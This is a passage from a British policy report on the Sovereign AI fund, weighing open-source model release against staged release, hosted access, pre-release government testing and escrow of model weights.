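Sovereign AI requires applicants for computing time to do substantial AI research in Britain, but it has published no requirement that companies share their models, code or research. It judges applications for dataset and laboratory grants on feasibility, impact, governance and value for money, with no separate criterion for openness. It shows its clearest preference for openness in one of its government contracts for making AI agents safer, where it favours products "built on open-source frameworks" because more people could adopt them.

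Private agreements could contain further terms. Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* noted in April that the fund's terms were not yet clear, and that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country. A company that agreed to this could still publish its models openly while employing its researchers in London.

The commercial case for secrecy is also weaker for some of the fund's companies than for others. Fractile, OLIX and Doubleword all help customers run models, so they would gain business if more people used open ones. A fund seeking only profit would therefore have some reason to want good open models to exist, as long as somebody else paid to train them.

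### The case for shared public technology

*Tech Giants and Giant Slayers* (Killock, 2026), a report from the campaign group Open Rights Group, argues for open technology as a route to sovereignty. Its slogan is "Public Code for Public Money", meaning that everyone should be able to use, check and improve software that taxpayers pay for. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, writes in a foreword that sovereignty does not require isolation and that open source generates £4 for every £1 invested.

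This argument is strong for ordinary software, because a council that dislikes its supplier can hire another company to maintain the same code, and other councils can reuse it. It is weaker for AI models. A programmer can read code line by line, but nobody can yet read a model's parameters that way, so publishing them makes a model easier to study but not transparent. Models also cost more to keep up to date. Nesta, a research foundation, reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has invested over €23 million in more than 60 open-source projects since 2022, an average of less than €400,000 each. That can pay a few programmers to maintain a useful piece of software for years, whereas a frontier model would be out of date within months and cost far more to replace.

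Free-riding makes costs harder to share. Nesta describes open-source software as a market failure, because everyone can use it whether or not they help to maintain it. It wants Britain to create a three-year, £1.6 billion maintenance fund, more than two and a half times the size of the Sovereign AI fund. Nesta accepts that other countries would benefit without paying, because British services depend on the same software. That reasoning holds when a project is cheap enough for Britain to want it even if nobody else contributes, but not for a frontier model, which Britain could not afford alone.

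Chatham House proposes that the Sovereign AI fund back open-source partners abroad. In support, it cites the government's website, GOV.UK, whose code other countries have copied and adapted, and it warns against building "rickety national silos". The fund invests in companies anchored in Britain, so it would have to change its rules to back such partners. It would also have to accept some projects that would never make money, and grants would suit those projects better than shares.

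The most promising projects are useful to many countries, cheap to maintain and hard to misuse. Britain already has an example in Inspect, AISI's published testing software. Shared datasets for Welsh or Gaelic would also qualify, as would tools for moving a service from one model to another. A general-purpose frontier model is too expensive to maintain and too easy to misuse to qualify.

### Releasing a model in stages

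A developer can release a model in stages instead of publishing it on the first day or keeping it closed for ever. It first gives the model to people it trusts, then sells hosted access with safeguards, and publishes the weights only when it has learned more about the risks. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse.

The early stages of a release can do a lot of good. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for only twelve days before releasing the weights, which gave defenders little time to fix vulnerabilities.

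Hosted access is safer for a dangerous model than restricting who can download the weights, because users never hold a copy they could leak. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked it within about a week.

MPs on the business committee listed weak safeguards for irreversible release as one of the gaps in British law, but the government could start with the companies it supports. In return for free computing time, a company could agree to let AISI test a model, with its refusals removed, before the company publishes the weights. If the model was no more dangerous than the open models already available, the company could publish it at once. Otherwise it would offer only hosted access until defenders had caught up. Some companies would dislike the delay, and AISI would need enough staff to test models promptly.

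A British developer could deposit its model's weights with a third party, which would release them to the government if the company failed or a foreign buyer withdrew the service. Software buyers sometimes make a similar arrangement for source code in case the supplier goes out of business. An American developer would probably refuse, and its government could forbid the transfer. But for a company that the fund supports, a deposit would give Britain most of the security of an open model without making the weights available to everyone else.
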